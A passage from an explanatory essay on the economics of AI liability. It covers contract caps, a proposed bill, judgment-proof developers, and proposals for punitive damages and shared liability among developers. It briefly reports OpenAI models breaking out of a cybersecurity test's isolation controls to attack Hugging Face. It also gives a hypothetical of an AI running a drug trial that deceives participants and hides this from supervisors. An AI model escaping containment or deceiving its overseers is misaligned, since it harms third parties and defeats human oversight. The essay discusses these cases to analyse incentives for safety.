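Only the ban on liability limits depends on reasonableness, which the bill doesn't define. A twelve-month cap might survive in a contract between a developer and a bank but not in one with a small clinic. Courts would have to decide case by case, without the list of factors in the UK Act. The bill could make caps less predictable for some years, even though its purpose is to make liability more certain.

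The bill's ban on contract terms that rule out a forum could affect AI contracts more than its rule on caps. A customer could argue that the arbitration clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts deny it a court, and that Anthropic's ban on class actions denies it a procedure. The companies would probably answer that the Federal Arbitration Act protects arbitration agreements, since the Supreme Court expects Congress to say so clearly when it overrides that law and the bill's ban doesn't mention arbitration.

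Businesses would gain less than the bill's language suggests. Only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue under it, although its findings mention harm to small businesses and its definition of harm includes financial injury. A company that deploys AI would have to bring an ordinary claim under state law and argue that the federal ban makes the cap unenforceable. That argument might succeed, since the ban also covers limits on liability under state law.

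The bill also doesn't clearly void the customer's indemnity. The indemnity OpenAI would get from the operator of the chemical plant, for example, leaves the neighbours' claim intact and only changes who finally pays. If a deployer has to pay in the developer's place, for example because a foreign developer is beyond the court's reach, the bill lets it recover the money from the developer. An indemnity that cancelled this right might count as a forbidden waiver. But in the more common case, where the neighbours sue the developer directly, the operator might still have to reimburse the developer.

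Senator Blackburn's draft repeats these provisions almost word for word in one of the seventeen titles of a larger AI bill. It gives the same people the right to sue, so businesses would face the same obstacle. Both proposals also contain liability rules for developers, including strict liability for some defective products.

### Does doubt about the cap keep suppliers careful?

A supplier that might lose its cap in court should expect to pay more than the capped amount. If q is the chance that a court sets the cap aside, L is the customer's loss and C is the cap, the supplier's expected payment after an accident for which it is liable is

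qL + (1 − q)C

If a supplier's liability is capped at $10 million and the customer loses $500 million, as Delta did, a 2% chance that a court won't enforce the cap raises the supplier's expected payment from $10 million to $19.8 million. A 10% chance raises it to $59 million. When the loss is far larger than the cap, even a small doubt about enforcement greatly increases the expected payment.

The effect on safety also depends on why courts set the cap aside. Suppose the invented developer has the same four levels of testing, but all $20 billion of harm now falls on customers whose contracts cap the developer's total liability at $1 billion. If the cap were certain to hold, the developer would spend nothing on testing. The table gives the chance of losing the cap that would make each higher level of testing worthwhile.

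| When courts might set the cap aside | Chance needed for $20m of testing | Chance needed for $60m of testing |
|---|---|---|
| However much the developer tested | About 16% | About 79% |
| Only if it spent nothing on testing | About 8% | No chance is high enough |

An exception to the cap for gross negligence more easily gets the developer to spend the first $20 million on testing, because that spending both halves the chance of an accident and keeps the cap in place. That testing would lower the total cost to society from $200 million to $120 million, close to the lowest possible $110 million. But the exception gives the developer no reason to spend more, since $20 million already protects it. The exception therefore encourages cheap, obvious precautions, such as trying an update on one computer, more than the expensive work of finding rare failures.

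The CrowdStrike case gives only limited support to this theory. Georgia's exception for gross negligence already existed before the outage, so if Delta's allegation is true, CrowdStrike skipped even a very cheap test despite the risk of losing the cap. But one failure can't show how many others the exception prevented, and CrowdStrike may have thought its testing was adequate.

The outage cost CrowdStrike far more than any capped payment to Delta. Its expenses for the outage and related matters, net of insurance, were about $178 million over the two fiscal years to January 2026, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual report. It recorded another $18 million in the following quarter. But these sums also cover matters such as shareholder lawsuits and government inquiries, which would have arisen even if every customer's cap were certain to hold. The company describes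 its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says insurance will cover all of them. Many customers may have treated their caps as binding, although some probably had small losses or accepted concessions instead.

Doubt about whether a court will enforce a cap matters most when the customer can afford to sue. Delta could hire lawyers to fight for $500 million, and it was still gathering evidence nearly two years after the outage. The parcel company had $60,000 of repair costs and a $40,000 cap. It would probably spend more than the $20,000 above the cap trying to prove gross negligence, so for customers of its size the cap works almost exactly as written. Arbitration is private, so a successful challenge to a cap may also do little to encourage other customers.

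## When does a cap between buyer and seller reduce safety?

An enforceable cap moves part of a loss from the seller to the buyer. This does not necessarily make the seller less careful, because a buyer who expects to bear more of the loss will pay less for the product. If the buyer can tell how safe the product is, a seller that cuts its testing has to accept a lower price, which offsets what it saves in damages.

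Coase (1960) made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* with a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer means paying the farmer $3. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have it removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the law changes which of the two is richer but not the size of the herd.

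Coase assumed at this stage that bargaining costs nothing, and called the assumption "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If that costs more than the deal is worth, they make no deal, and the initial legal rule determines the outcome. Economists now call the result under costless bargaining the Coase theorem, though according to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), Coase did not consider it the article's central insight.

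### If customers bear the $20 billion

The hypothetical developer chose among four levels of testing for a model that might cause $20 billion of harm. Suppose all the harm now falls on its customers, and the contract frees the developer from any liability. Customers reduce the price they will pay by the loss they expect. In the table, the developer's cost is its testing bill plus that price cut, and bold marks the lowest cost in each column.

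| Spending on testing | Customers' expected loss | Developer's cost if customers see the testing | Developer's cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200m | $200m | **$200m** |
| $20m | $100m | $120m | $220m |
| $60m | $50m | **$110m** | $260m |
| $120m | $40m | $160m | $320m |

If customers can see the testing, the developer spends $60 million on it, which is also the best amount for society. A cap of any size would give the same result, because the developer would have to lower its price by as much as the cap saves it in damages.

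If customers can't see the testing, the price doesn't depend on it, so the developer saves money by not testing. Customers who understand this assume that it hasn't tested and subtract $200 million from the price they will pay. The developer ends up $90 million worse off than if it could prove that it had tested.

The developer could recover that $90 million by promising to pay for all the losses. The promise would make $60 million of testing its cheapest option, and customers who understood this would stop subtracting anything from the price they would pay. A small promise wouldn't work, since this developer spends nothing on testing unless it could owe at least $4 billion. Published AI contracts cap liability at about a year's fees. That could mean customers already know enough about safety to price it, or that the market isn't rewarding safety, and we can't tell which from the contracts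 alone.

### Why the price may not reflect the risk

Customers can test a model for common mistakes, but they can't easily learn the odds of a rare disaster. Suppose 100 models like the invented one reach the market. If each developer spent $20 million on testing, the chance of seeing no accident would be about 61%. If each spent $60 million, it would be about 78%. Customers could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which developers had done the extra testing. Disclosure rules and outside evaluations would help, and Weil and Arnold argue for them partly because better-informed companies can divide up liability more efficiently.

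Competition can also discourage developers from promising adequate damages. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) analyzes a competitive market in which buyers can't see a seller's precautions and some buyers are more accident-prone than others. Sellers have a reason to cut both the damages they promise and the price, because that attracts low-risk buyers. In an AI market, a developer that offered full cover might attract chemical plants, while a rival with a low cap and a lower price attracted customers who write marketing copy. Once every seller competes this way, the promised damages are too low to give sellers enough reason to test carefully.

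Customers may also underestimate the risk even when they can see the testing. If they estimate the chance of an accident at less than 80% of its true value, the hypothetical developer cuts its testing from $60 million to $20 million. If they estimate it at less than 20%, the developer stops testing. People often have no experience of very rare events, so errors of this size are plausible, though nobody has measured them among AI customers.

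A monopolist whose customers are all alike can raise its price by every dollar of loss that its testing saves them, so having only one seller is not a problem in itself. According to Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, the problem arises when customers differ and the seller can't charge them different prices.

Suppose a developer has fifty customers who use its model to draft letters and fifty who use it to run warehouses. More testing would save each drafting customer $1 million in expected losses and each warehouse customer $3 million, or $200 million in all. The warehouse customers already value the model well above its price, so the drafting customers determine how high the price can go. They would pay only $1 million more for a safer model. The developer could raise its revenue by $100 million, so it would skip the testing if it cost $150 million.

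In this situation the developer also prefers not to promise damages, because most of the money would go to the warehouse customers, whom it would rather charge more. Hua and Spier find that when the most accident-prone customers value the product least, the seller instead accepts liability voluntarily and invests the right amount in safety.

This model fits AI imperfectly because developers usually charge by use and negotiate separately with large customers, which lets them charge some high-risk customers more. The problem remains among customers who buy the same amount of service for very different purposes.

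### Losses that fall on strangers

The neighbours of the chemical plant don't buy the model, so they can't pay less for a dangerous one. But if the operator would have to compensate them in full for their losses, it has the same reason as any other customer to pay more for a well-tested model.

A cap on the seller's liability can reduce safety when the buyer can't pay for the harm it causes. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, found that making the manufacturer liable is undesirable when its customers can pay for the harm themselves. When customers are alike but have limited assets, they found that the best rule is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the customer pays what it can and the manufacturer pays the rest.

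Suppose the plant's operator can pay only $1 billion of the damages from a $20 billion accident, and the developer owes the neighbours nothing. Without testing, the operator expects to pay $10 million in damages. Testing that costs $20 million would reduce that to $5 million, so the operator would pay only $5 million more for a tested model. The developer therefore doesn't test, even though the operator can see everything the developer does. Under residual liability, the developer would owe the other $19 billion. It would then bear the whole expected harm, partly through a lower price and partly through damages, and would spend $60 million on testing if it could pay what it owed.

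The uncapped indemnity that OpenAI requires from its customers can produce a similar division if the neighbours win a claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI bears whatever the operator can't reimburse. In that case, the indemnity would weaken OpenAI's incentives less than its wording suggests. But if a court held only the operator liable, the neighbours would bear whatever the operator couldn't pay.

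Hay and Spier found that residual liability distorts how much of the product people buy when customers who value it more are also more (or less) likely to harm others.

An incident in July 2026 harmed a company that had no role as a buyer. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models got past the controls isolating a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the models' actions as unintended. Its customers were not using the models in the test, so no contract with a deployer set a cap, and no buyer could demand a discount for the risk.

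Hugging Face couldn't have bargained with OpenAI beforehand, because it had no way of knowing that the test threatened it. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which AI model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could really do. It concluded in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Customers pay for the safety of the product they use and have little reason to pay for safer tests inside a developer's laboratory. For accidents of this kind, the developer's financial reasons to be careful have to come from lawsuits by third parties, regulation and its reputation.

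### When both companies can prevent an accident

The analysis so far covers cases where only the developer can make an accident less likely. Deployers often can too, for example by having staff approve an AI agent's riskier actions. Economists call this *two-sided care*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to such cases and concludes that if a liability rule leaves a party without exposure, that party will invest too little in prevention.

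Suppose an AI model directs the robots in a warehouse, and an accident would cost $100 million. The developer can test the model for $1 million, and the deployer can supervise it for $1 million. The chance of an accident is 10% if neither acts, 6% if one does and 3% if both do. The deployer can't see the testing, so the developer can't charge more for it.

| Developer's share of the loss | Who takes care | Precautions plus expected loss |
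|---|---|---|
| All | Developer | $7m |
| Half | Both | $5m |
| Almost none, because of a cap | Deployer | $7m |

Each company compares the $1 million cost of its precaution with the reduction in its own expected loss. When the other company is already careful, a precaution removes $3 million of total expected loss, so it is worthwhile only for a company that bears more than a third of the loss. Both take care if the developer's share is between one third and two thirds. For the developer to bear more than a third, a cap would have to be above about $33 million, which is far more than a year's fees for most customers.

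Sharing the loss doesn't always lead both companies to take precautions. If each precaution cost $2 million, it would still be best for both companies to act, but each would need to bear more than two thirds of the loss, which is impossible. A rule based on conduct can solve this. If the developer pays for the accident unless the deployer failed to supervise, the deployer spends $2 million on supervision to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. The developer then bears the loss, so it spends $2 million on testing to save $3 million.

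Fully protecting the deployer would be as harmful as fully protecting the developer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers who choose how carefully to check AI work, and their effort falls to zero as their share of the harm does. Even deployers who bear more of the harm check too little, because some of the benefit of checking goes to others through shared tools and legal precedents.

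There is a case for having developers bear the larger share of losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites economic analyses which find that developers can usually avoid harm at the lowest cost, and that the operator's role shrinks as models become more autonomous or when the developer knows more than the operator. Twelve-month caps instead leave most of a large loss with the deployer.

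### Models of the AI supply chain

Two recent papers model how much a developer and its deployers spend on safety when each can rely on the other. They use similar setups but reach different conclusions about whether a rule can make safety worse.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) begins with a model of one developer and one deployer. The developer brings an AI system to some level of safety, and the deployer then raises it further. Each additional improvement costs more than the last. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the companies agree how to split that revenue before either invests. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.

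In their worked example, the final safety level is 0.50 without regulation. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the deployer alone lowers it to 0.49, because the developer knows that the deployer has to reach the minimum and so can do less itself. If the companies split revenue equally, for instance, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero, and the deployer spends nearly all its revenue on safety.

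Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety whenever the two companies share the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't lower it. Minimums for both companies can raise it. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the deployer doubles the final safety level and makes both companies better off. Each would gain if both did more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to do it.

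The paper is about minimum standards, not damages, but a contract that leaves the deployer to pay for accidents might similarly let the developer rely on the deployer's efforts.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for a market with one developer and several competing deployers. In the main version of its analysis, the deployers bear all accident costs. The developer first trains its model to be safer and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. A safer model saves the deployers money, so they agree to higher fees, and the developer profits from safety even though it isn't liable for anything.

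But the developer gets only part of those savings, so it may spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The deployers would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so this doesn't happen. Competition generally pushes the deployers' own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also considers a regulator that moves some of the existing accident costs from the deployers to the developer. Safety spending and profits stay the same and only the fees go up, which is Coase's result applied to an AI supply chain. Adding new liability, by contrast, increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which can reduce safety spending when many accidents are unavoidable.

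Minimum standards don't lower safety in Tsoy's model. Tsoy says this result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because their model uses simpler cost assumptions and doesn't directly include competition and fee bargaining. It is hard to say which model better describes AI companies, because neither paper tests its predictions against real contracts or spending.

Tsoy's finding that the division of liability doesn't matter also rests on strong assumptions. The paper assumes that deployers know how much safety training the developer has done before they agree a fee. It also assumes that when the developer is liable, the two companies agree on the deployer's safety spending along with the fee, so neither can hide its carelessness from the other. The paper covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancellations, and excludes catastrophic risks.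 It therefore gives some reason to think caps do little harm in cases like the chatbot's, but it doesn't apply to the $20 billion accident.

### Using an indemnity to encourage care

A developer that offers an indemnity can require the customer to be careful in return. For example, OpenAI's copyright indemnity stops covering outputs if the customer disables the safety features.

Suppose a customer faces a possible $5 million copyright claim, and a filter reduces the chance of it from 0.2% to 0.1% a year.

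| Who pays the claim | Customer's expected cost with the filter on | With the filter off | Customer's saving from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| The developer, with no conditions | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The developer, only if the filter is on | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

An unconditional indemnity removes the customer's reason to use the filter. An indemnity that requires the filter gives the customer a stronger reason to use it than no indemnity would, because turning it off means losing coverage and bearing the whole claim. That incentive can be too strong, leading a customer to keep a filter that costs it $7,000 in lost work but prevents only $5,000 of expected loss. The developer still has an incentive to prevent claims, since it pays those that arise despite the filter.

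The condition works only if customers expect the developer to pay when they meet it. A designer who always edits the pictures already fails another of OpenAI's conditions, so the threat of losing the indemnity might not change what the designer does.

The developer also needs to be able to check whether the customer meets the condition. It can see on its own servers whether a customer has switched off a filter, but it can't easily see how attentively the customer's staff review an agent's work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes tying cover to disclosure and monitoring, with a retention so that the customer still pays part of every loss. According to the paper, fully protected customers may use agents for riskier work, and the developer must keep some of the liability because it would otherwise minimise what it spends on safety.

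The published contracts offer customers no indemnity for physical accidents, so developers have no cover to withdraw from careless customers. A developer could offer to pay the first $10 million of injury claims against a plant whose staff approve every valve command. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calculates that such a promise is worthwhile for the developer only if the extra business exceeds the expected claims. Full cover is easiest to provide for coding work, where losses are smaller, while financial work would need lower limits on some losses or reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself).

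## What changes when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

If a court orders a developer with $5 billion to pay $20 billion, the developer goes bankrupt and most of the harm stays with the victims. The developer's wealth limits what it pays just as a $5 billion cap would, though no contract or statute sets that limit. A customer that proves gross negligence may defeat a cap in a contract, but it still can't collect more than the developer has. Unlike a cap in a contract, this limit also affects third parties.

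Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Companies in that position spend too little on safety and take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of the problem among companies with environmental liabilities, such as oil drillers.

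### How much a developer must have to lose

In the accident model, a company's assets, A, work like a liability limit. If they are smaller than the harm, the company minimises x + p(x)A, its safety spending plus the chance of an accident times what it can lose. Extra testing is then worthwhile for the company only if

A > extra cost ÷ fall in the chance of an accident

For the invented developer, whose model might do $20 billion of harm, the formula gives these thresholds.

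| Increase in testing | Extra cost | Fall in the chance of an accident | Developer must have more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20m | $20m | 0.5 percentage points | $4bn |
| $20m to $60m | $40m | 0.25 percentage points | $16bn |
| $60m to $120m | $60m | 0.05 percentage points | $120bn |

The first two thresholds are the same as those for a liability limit. The third cannot be reached, because no developer can lose $120 billion in an accident that causes only $20 billion of harm.

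A developer with limited assets may also release a model it should have kept back. Suppose the release would bring it $80 million in profit and benefit nobody else. Even with the best choice of testing, the model would cost society $110 million, so it shouldn't reach the market. A developer with $5 billion in assets expects to pay only $45 million for testing and damages, so it releases the model.

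### Why negligence and strict liability differ here

Shavell found that negligence is less vulnerable than strict liability to the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. This is because the last dollar of required testing removes the developer's whole liability under negligence, while more testing under strict liability only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay.

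Suppose courts set due care at $60 million of testing, and the developer has $10 billion. Under strict liability, its cheapest choice is to spend $20 million on testing, for an expected total of $70 million including liability. Under negligence, that choice would still cost $70 million, but spending $60 million on testing would free it from all liability, so it does that instead. Negligence produces the right amount of testing from any developer with more than $8 billion, while strict liability does so only above $16 billion. A developer with less than $8 billion would choose to be negligent, so the two rules have the same effect on it.

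Later work complicates this ranking. Shavell treated care as effort, but care can also cost money. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the company would lose that money anyway when the accident happened, so spending it on care costs slightly less in expectation. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that negligence can be better for society than strict liability, worse or no different. The discount hardly matters for very rare accidents. A developer that spends $60 million on testing and still faces a 0.25% chance of an accident gets a discount of about $150,000, which wouldn't change any choice in the example.

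The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing what due care is. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence would push developers only towards well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. If courts accepted $20 million of testing as due care because everything beyond it was experimental, a developer able to pay the full $20 billion would stop there under negligence but spend $60 million under strict liability. So negligence may work better for developers of moderate wealth, and strict liability for rich ones.

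Negligence liability does not deter unwise releases. Like Shavell's careful taxi drivers, a developer that has spent its $60 million on precautions does not have to pay for the accidents that still happen, so it would release the $80 million model no matter how much money it had.

### Can frontier developers pay?

Trout asked in 2025 whether the leading developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. The table gives Trout's figures and answers, with newer figures where companies or journalists have published them.

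| Company | Finances in Trout's 2025 article | Could it pay $20bn? | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions each | Almost certainly | Google had more cash than Anthropic in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $300bn; estimated loss of $5bn in 2024 | Unclear | $122bn raised in March 2026, at a valuation of $852bn |
| Anthropic | Valuation of about $60bn; revenue running at about $2bn a year | Probably not, unless it could raise more money | About $131bn on hand |
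| xAI | Valuation of $80bn | More likely than other start-ups | None found |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Revenue from under $10m to about $900m a year | Probably not | None found |

Trout doubted the start-ups because their main assets are algorithms and skilled staff. Creditors can't easily sell algorithms, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a rival. Trout was more confident about xAI, partly because of founder Elon Musk's personal fortune. But shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts, so victims might have to rely on Musk choosing to pay.

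Anthropic could now pay the $20 billion more than six times over, so in the invented example it would have a financial reason to choose $60 million of testing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus shows it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) finds that only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June.

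The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. The $122 billion figure comes from a secondary account, Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). It measures what investors put in or promised, so it doesn't show how much remains. It suggests that OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic also has other claims on its cash. Mowshowitz reports that it has committed about $800 billion to computing, and Williams calculates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim money alongside the victims of an accident. If it owed the victims $200 billion and the suppliers $300 billion, and they shared $131 billion in proportion to those debts, the victims would get about $52 billion.

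The suppliers' claims reduce what victims receive more than they reduce the developer's reason to be careful, because its owners lose everything with or without those claims. The owners can also have much more to lose than the company's cash. A developer facing a $200 billion judgment could sell new shares to pay it, as long as investors still thought the business was worth more than the debt. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, but a disaster would lower that value. Trout thought OpenAI's investors might respond to a $20 billion liability by putting in more money or by rushing to sell. The most a developer could pay is therefore somewhere between its cash and its valuation, and nobody can know where until an accident happens.

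### Harms of $1 billion, $20 billion and $1 trillion

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. To compare harms of different sizes, suppose the invented developer has a fifth option of spending $1 billion on testing to reduce the chance of an accident to 0.05%. The table shows how much testing would be best for society and how much two developers would choose under strict liability.

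| Harm if the accident happens | Best for society | Developer with $5bn | Developer with $131bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20bn | $60m | $20m | $60m |
| $1tn | $1bn | $20m | $120m |

Both developers can pay $1 billion in full, so they make the choice that is best for society. Here that means not testing, because the first $20 million spent on testing would reduce expected harm by only $5 million. Only the smallest start-ups would be unable to pay $1 billion.

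If the harm is $20 billion, the richer developer still makes the right choice and the poorer one doesn't. The largest companies and Anthropic are now in the richer developer's position, and OpenAI probably is too.

If the harm is $1 trillion, even the richer developer spends far too little on testing. Raising its spending from $120 million to $1 billion would save society $1.5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only about $197 million. The developer would need more than about $587 billion to lose before the extra $880 million was worth spending. OpenAI's valuation is above that and Anthropic's cash is far below it, so the choice could depend on whether the owners think they would lose only the cash or the whole company.

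Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). Anthropic's cash would barely cover damage on the scale of Katrina, and no company could cover the cost of a pandemic like COVID-19.

A developer also has no financial reason to limit harm beyond the point where damages would bankrupt it, as an essay in Noema points out. A developer with $131 billion would gain nothing financially from an emergency shutdown plan that reduced a $1 trillion disaster to $200 billion, because it would lose everything either way.

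Trout argued in 2024 that raising a liability limit far above $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers more careful, and that they would scale back their activity instead. That is true unless developers can still buy a useful precaution, such as the $1 billion option. Trout gives no measurements, and probably none exist for AI. Scaling back may also be the right response to a $1 trillion risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

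### What a race between developers adds

Competition can lead a developer to test too little even if it could pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose raising spending on testing from $20 million to $60 million would delay release by a few weeks, and the developer would lose $100 million of profit to rivals with equally good products. Including the lost profit, the extra testing would cost the developer $140 million and save it at most $50 million in expected damages, so it spends only $20 million. Society loses nothing when customers choose an equally good and equally safe rival, so $60 million is still the best amount for society.

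Trout concluded, to his surprise and contrary to his earlier work, that frontier developers' limited ability to pay was not the main reason to expect them to take too little care. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the benefit rivals get from safety research they didn't pay for. Start-ups that lose money need fast growth to keep their investors, so falling behind may worry them more than an unlikely disaster. Competition rewards developers much more for reducing invented answers, which customers notice, than for preventing rare disasters.

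Trout's evidence for neglect is indirect. It includes press reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous abilities or running them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have more priority. These facts are consistent with a race, but also with limited liability or with a belief that the risk is small. Trout also offers his gut feeling that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

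Courts can't easily hold a developer liable for harm it causes by making others hurry. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then moves faster and releases something harmful. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Shavell reviewed several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, including compulsory insurance, and found each imperfect. Regulation doesn't depend on a company's assets, but the regulator has to know what to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) also examined rules that let only companies with enough assets take part in a risky activity, which can shut out companies that should be allowed in.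 A $20 billion minimum, for example, would exclude a small developer that was willing to test properly and pay for the expected harm of $50 million.

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in smaller cases where the way an AI system failed suggests that it could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

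In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million.

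If such awards worked perfectly, they would fix the problem in the last row of the table above. A developer that had spent $120 million on testing would expect to pay 0.2% of $1 trillion in punitive damages, and spending another $880 million would cut that by $1.5 billion. It would do so even if it had only $131 billion, because it would owe a few billion dollars after a near miss instead of a sum it couldn't pay after a disaster. But if only one catastrophic risk in four led to a lawsuit before the disaster, each award would have to be four times as large to have the same effect, and a small start-up couldn't pay it.

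The proposal would require a change in US law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they hesitate to award many times the compensation, while the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the legal article behind the proposal, adds that tort law has no precedent for making a defendant pay for harm that never happened. It argues that the change is more likely to come from legislation than from court rulings, since judges couldn't change the rule for AI alone and can't announce it before a case arrives.

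Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the jury in the example had found a 0.02% chance instead of 0.2%, the award would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has evidence from an actual failure.

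Near misses may not happen, or developers may learn to prevent them without reducing the larger danger. A developer could train its model never to deceive trial volunteers while doing nothing about its tendency to deceive its supervisors. To discourage this, the summary proposes larger damages awards where the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if developers don't expect near misses.

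The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that at least some warnings come before larger harms, since it raised the question of what a more capable model might do. Under Weil's proposal, Hugging Face could have asked a jury to consider that question. The case also suggests that developers might run fewer tests of what their models can do if accidents during safety tests led to billions in punitive damages.

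Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that juries' estimates would send developers a clear signal, and suspects that some developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for every large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the risks. A fee paid in advance doesn't depend on near misses or on the developer surviving a disaster, but it relies on the experts' estimates, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

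### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman's proposal, published on the legal site Lawfare, would make frontier developers cover damages that one of them caused but can't pay. It is modeled on the US state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. The developer that caused the disaster would pay first. The others would divide the rest according to each one's risk, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

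Suppose a developer with $30 billion causes $150 billion of harm. It pays everything it has, and four rivals share the remaining $120 billion. If the formula sets their shares at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $48 billion, $36 billion, $24 billion and $12 billion.

The rivals now have a reason to help pay for the developer's testing. On its own, the developer would spend $60 million on it. Spending another $60 million would reduce the chance of the accident from 0.25% to 0.2%, which is worth $75 million to society but only $15 million to the developer. The four rivals could together cover the remaining $45 million, because the extra testing would reduce their expected payments by $60 million. No rival would cover it alone, since even the largest would save only $24 million.

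The plan therefore works only if rivals can cooperate and check on each other. Friedman suggests they could agree on safety standards and outside audits, share safety research and form a jointly owned insurer, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. The incentive may be weaker than it looks, because developers guard their methods from the rivals that would inspect them. If the formula counts computing power and revenue but not testing, a developer also can't lower its share by testing more.

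Friedman's most serious concern is moral hazard, since rivals would be paying for a developer's accidents. His main safeguard is that nobody else pays until the developer has nothing left, so it risks as much as before. But he also considers cases where society would want the developer to survive, for instance because it was close to a safety breakthrough or because a less careful company might buy its assets. If rivals started paying after the first $10 billion, the developer with $30 billion would have only $10 billion at risk and would cut its spending on testing from $60 million to $20 million. Friedman suggests offsetting this by making the developer repay its rivals over time.

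The money might also be missing when victims needed it, because a major AI accident would probably lower the value of every developer just as each received a bill for tens of billions of dollars. Friedman acknowledges that the proposal also does nothing unless courts first hold the developer liable. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* estimates that a similar form of joint liability would raise the largest harm that could be paid for less than tenfold, even with every company contributing. That would cover several disasters the size of Hurricane Katrina, but one on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic would still leave victims with most of the loss.

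## Why do insurers avoid the largest AI losses, and can insurance still improve safety?

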